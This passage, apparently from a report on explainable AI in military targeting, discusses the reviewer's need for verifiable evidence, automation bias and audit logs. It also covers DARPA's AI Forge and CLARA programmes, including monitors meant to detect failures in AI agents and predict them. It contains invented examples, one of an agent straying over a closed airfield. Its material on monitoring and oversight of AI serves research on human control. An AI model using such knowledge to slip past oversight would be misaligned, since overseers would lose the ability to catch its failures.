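
The explanation also has to give her something she can check. "Communication pattern: 0.41" might be a faithful account of the man's score, but she could do little with it. A list of the calls with their dates would be more useful, because she might notice that they stopped when the phone changed hands. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve individual decisions when they help people verify the answer.

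Explanations could instead speed up approval. Three plausible reasons beside a name may make a case look already examined, which would encourage automation bias. In the Army's first convoy experiment, one extra line of detail made people accept more bad advice. A commander who measures a targeting team by its output would also have reason to prefer explanations that get targets approved quickly.

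After a strike, investigators need to know what the reviewer saw and when. A saved explanation would help them decide whether she ignored a clear warning or never received one. Because the explanation may not be faithful to the model, they would also need the original data and the exact model version so they could run it again and check. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release makes these records more important, since the model may have changed by the time an inquiry begins.

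Recording how long each review took would be easy, and investigators might learn more from those times than from the software's explanations. If the logs showed thousands of approvals at 20 seconds each, they would have good reason to doubt that anyone had weighed the evidence, whatever explanations the software had displayed.

### Does military AI have to be explainable?

The laws of war do not explicitly require machines to be explainable, but Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. The disagreement is over how much a commander must understand about a system to meet such a duty.

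Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between the predictability and understandability of military AI. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. Holland Michel considers both important for using military AI responsibly, and argues that the level required depends on the system, the mission and the people involved.

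Understanding a system matters most in conditions that its testers did not cover. An operator who knows that a classifier depends on the outline of a vehicle, rather than knowing only its average accuracy, can predict that camouflage netting may fool it, even if nobody has tested it on netting.

Nathan Wood (2024) is more sceptical in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He objects to exaggerated hopes for explainable AI, though he does not oppose its use by the armed forces. He points out that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, and that most of those with AI use types simple enough to explain easily. He argues that explanations of opaque systems mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while the people who use these systems in the field depend more on how well the human and machine work together. Wood also warns that an explainable system may seem less likely to make mistakes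 than it is.

Wood's view fits the experience of the test pilots who came to trust Auto-GCAS, which gave no reasons for its actions. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also emphasises testing and training. He told Military Times that service members need to understand the limitations of AI systems and recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

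This approach depends on thorough testing, but the January strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove blockers. NSPM-11 still requires rigorous testing and calls for a national security curriculum on AI. If new models arrive within 30 days of release, operators will have little time to learn where each one fails.

Testing is also harder for some tasks than for others. When a defensive system fires at an incoming missile, its crew soon finds out whether it hit. When software flags a person as a suspected militant, the military may never learn whether the person was one, especially if the person dies in a strike. Without that feedback, the military cannot build a reliable record of the software's accuracy through use.

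Targeting software can have high overall accuracy even when many of the people it flags are civilians. In a hypothetical example, software searches for 2,000 fighters among 100,000 adults. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 98,000 civilians. Its overall accuracy is 98.8 per cent, but its list contains 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, which means more than a third of the names are wrong.

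Wood's argument is therefore strongest for weapons with a narrow task and clear results, and weakest for software that recommends people as targets. Someone reviewing these recommendations has to check individual names, which an accuracy figure can't help them do. An explanation of how the model works may not help much either. The reviewer mainly needs the intelligence behind each name, including any evidence against targeting that person, and enough time to read it. A rule that guaranteed both would do more to address the failures alleged in Gaza than a general requirement that the software be explainable.

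## AI Forge, the American programme begun in 2026

In 2026, five years after its Explainable AI programme ended, DARPA began AI Forge, another programme on understanding AI systems. It pays university teams to work on problems that matter to the armed forces and intelligence agencies but offer AI companies little immediate profit. DARPA now wants evidence that an explanation is true of the system, which it did not ask for directly in 2016, but it no longer requires teams to test their explanations on people.

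### From the Action Plan to a university competition

According to the House Science Committee (2026), the idea for AI Forge came from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. The plan called for a DARPA-led programme on AI interpretability (making AI systems understandable to people), control and resistance to attack. The plan's reason, as Breaking Defense reported, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. This reasoning treats explaining an output and predicting behaviour as nearly the same problem, although people can sometimes do one without the other.

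DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and worked closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the title of its web page shows.

In January 2026, the organisers held a workshop with eight companies that build the most advanced AI models and with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting research agenda contains 15 challenges, five of them on interpretability. In its launch announcement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months.

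A university can submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, a Governing Council then invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners. The winners get 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate their results to the council. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, put each project at $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, and teams requested computing separately.

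Twelve months is short for research on explanation. The 2017 programme planned 18 months for its first phase alone. A team that wanted to test a new method on trained analysts would have to start recruiting them almost at once. But West Point is participating, so some teams might have easier access to military volunteers than earlier researchers did.

The total budget is unclear. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces an official announcement that lists AI Forge at $40 million, with no funding source or time period. If all of it went to projects at the first cycle's cap, it would fund about 26.

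By late August 2026, the first cycle had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The forum then had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA names no winners on its programme page, though it may have made awards without publicising them. A 12-month project that began after August 2026 cannot finish before late August 2027.

### What "operational interpretability" means

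The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets the goal of moving from "explanations in routine settings" to "operational interpretability". Operational interpretability covers methods that people can verify, work on large systems and suit a particular user's job. These methods should help personnel understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and decide what to do.

DARPA gives no worked example. In an invented one, analysts use a classifier that labels vehicles. A heat map over the tube on a vehicle's roof would be a routine explanation of the label "launcher". An operational answer might come from these steps:

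1. Engineers switch off a group of neurons that respond to long cylinders. The label disappears from 45 of 50 pictures of launchers. Switching off a random group of the same size removes it from only 2.
2. They predict that the classifier will also mistake lorries carrying pipes for launchers.
3. They try it on 40 new pictures of such lorries, and it calls 28 of them launchers.
4. They tell analysts to find a second source before accepting the label on any vehicle with a long load.

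This answer would count because other engineers could repeat the tests and analysts would know when to be careful. An analyst still could not use it to determine whether the vehicle in front of her is a launcher.

### Finding causes inside a model

In its challenge on causal interpretability, DARPA asks how researchers can turn early academic work into tests that operators can use. It writes that many current methods show only that a feature "mattered". The agency wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they behave under stress and how they change during operation. Network dissection, for example, cannot show that a neuron affected the label.

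Such tests get much harder as models grow. Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, either of which can produce the label "launcher" on its own. Switching off one group doesn't change the label, so an engineer who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs.

Researchers also need access to the components. DARPA promises universities access to frontier models, and the forum's guidance asks teams to estimate the "compute or model credits" they need. If the credits cover only ordinary online access, teams will have to do this work on models whose internal settings are public and hope that the results also hold for the frontier models.

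### Tracing a failure through hundreds of steps

Another challenge is to find the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of interactions. The cause could be a small early mistake, an outside input or a gradual drift in behaviour. DARPA wants methods that work without access to the model's internals, which would suit an armed force that buys a commercial product.

In an invented example, an AI agent plans a month of supply deliveries in 200 steps, and a unit runs out of fuel at the end. Investigators restart the agent several times from its saved state at step 100. If the unit nearly always runs out again, the mistake probably came before step 100. If it rarely does, the mistake probably came later. By halving the range each time, the investigators can narrow 200 steps to one in about eight rounds. They might find that the agent had read a distance in miles as kilometres. They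 could then correct that step and check whether the fuel lasts.

This search works only if a single step caused most of the damage, so it would miss a gradual drift. Investigators also cannot return the outside world to an earlier state, as they can the software. The search depends on a complete log, so it makes sense that DARPA wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep verifiable records of its interactions.

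### Explanations that a machine writes and a machine checks

Experts cannot explain every output by hand, so DARPA also wants software that turns a model's raw behaviour into explanations for different users. The software should work on text, images, sound and other sensor data. In 2016 DARPA had proposed story generation as a way to explain AI systems, but it now warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and "a dangerous sense of over-trust". The warning fits the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations increased overreliance.

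DARPA's remedy is continuous verification, but the result depends on how the software does it. If another language model judges whether each explanation is faithful, the verdict may depend heavily on which model the developers chose, as Young found with the hint test. A stronger but slower check would be to change the input that an explanation mentions and run the system again.

Even a good checker misses some unfaithful explanations. Suppose software writes 10,000 explanations a day and 500 are unfaithful. If a checker catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the faithful ones, users see 8,650 explanations, of which 100 are unfaithful. The unfaithful share falls from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. This large improvement also gives users less reason to check for themselves, and they may be less prepared for the 100 that remain.

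### Agents and AI-made science

DARPA wants to explain whole sequences of actions by agents, which pursue goals by planning and using other software. An agent might send a drone over a closed airfield because it misunderstood its goal, made a poor plan, received a wrong answer from a mapping tool or relied on an old note in its memory. A log could show that the agent had opened the note, but not whether the note changed its plan. Engineers could test that by deleting the note and running the agent again.

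When a monitor detects unusual behaviour, DARPA wants interpretability tools to identify possible causes that people can test. Researchers might develop behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, or trace a behaviour to a particular part of training. Atrey and colleagues made a similar recommendation about heat maps of game-playing agents.

The remaining challenge is to evaluate scientific work by AI systems with more knowledge than the experts who check it. Software can check a formal proof or rerun a program, but a hypothesis in biology may take years to confirm. DARPA wants "traceable evidence packages" that identify errors and combine uncertain judgements from people and machines. It also wants researchers to test whether automated judges are reliable. This challenge concerns verifying results more than explaining how the model found them.

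### How the goals have changed since 2016

| | Explainable AI, 2016 | AI Forge, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User | An analyst or operator who knows the subject but not machine learning | Operators and other "distinct user roles" |
| What needs explaining | Recommendations, a vehicle's missions, and a system's strengths and weaknesses | Internal mechanisms, long sequences of actions, whole agents and scientific results |
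| Evidence | A rationale the user can understand | Causal claims that people can test, and records they can audit |
| Measure of success | User satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust | "Mission-relevant benchmarks" |

The AI Forge agenda corrects a weakness in the earlier programme, which had no direct measure of whether explanations were faithful to the model. An explanation that people like but that misdescribes the model should now fail evaluation.

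DARPA does not require the agenda to include experiments with human users. A team could choose a benchmark that measures how often analysts reject wrong advice with and without an explanation. It could also choose one that software runs alone, such as how accurately an explanation predicts the model's errors.

One reason to start with software is that automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat than tests with people. A 12-month project also may not produce anything ready for an operator, and showing people an explanation before anyone knows whether it is true could waste their time.

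Accurate information can still lead people to make worse decisions, as in the Army's first convoy experiment, or people may reject it, as some players did in the StarCraft study. The explanations in both cases could still get full marks on a software benchmark. DARPA's stated aim is "effective human oversight and informed decision-making", and it can find out whether an explanation achieves that only by observing people.

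### The second cycle's agenda

The agenda for the second cycle has nine challenges, down from 15. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The guiding question is whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find their causes and correct them. Automated explanation no longer has its own heading, though teams could still use it for either challenge.

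Predicting a system's failures is a clearer research goal than making the system understandable, because researchers can count correct warnings and false alarms. But prediction is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in 100 of 100,000 missions. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other missions would produce 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings would be correct, and operators would soon ignore them, a problem the designers of Auto-GCAS also faced.

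Finding out why a classifier fails could make warnings about its failures more useful. If engineers know that it fails when snow covers a vehicle's outline, they can limit the warnings to snowy conditions and suggest a different sensor.

A new area, AI assurance, takes over the evaluation of scientific results. It also covers whether people can "justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change". This resembles the appropriate trust that DARPA wanted in 2016, but the evidence might serve an official rather than the operator. Test results could justify the official's decision to approve a system for a mission, but the operator still has to decide whether to accept the system's next recommendation.

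### CLARA: explanation by logical proof

DARPA is also funding an approach closer to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), which the agency launched in February. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. Developers often attach a reasoning program to a language model or similar system, but DARPA considers the resulting assurance weak. It wants teams to build the learning and reasoning parts together, using components such as neural networks, Bayesian models and logic programs.

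Learned models handle many kinds of data but are hard to explain, while logical systems are easier to verify but cope less well with large and varied problems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes this as a longstanding trade-off that DARPA hopes to overcome. The agency expects teams to produce open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

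In an invented example, a drone's planning software follows a rule that no route may pass within 500 metres of an air-defence launcher. A neural network labels an object in a photograph as a launcher, and a map places it 300 metres from the proposed route. The software rejects the route and gives the rule, the label and the distance as its proof. This explanation is faithful because the software used those three items to reach its conclusion. An operator can also check each of them.

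The proof cannot show that the vehicle is a launcher. If the network has mistaken a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, the logic is still valid but the drone takes an unnecessary detour. The risk of error also grows when a conclusion depends on several learned labels. If three labels each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only about 86 per cent of the time.

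A proof can also be too long for an operator to read. DARPA wants CLARA's proofs to offer "strong logical explainability" and to be practical to compute, but a proof that a computer can check in a moment may have thousands of steps, and an operator may have time for only three or four. Someone would still have to choose which steps to show, and a summary that left out the network's doubtful label could make the conclusion look more certain than it is.
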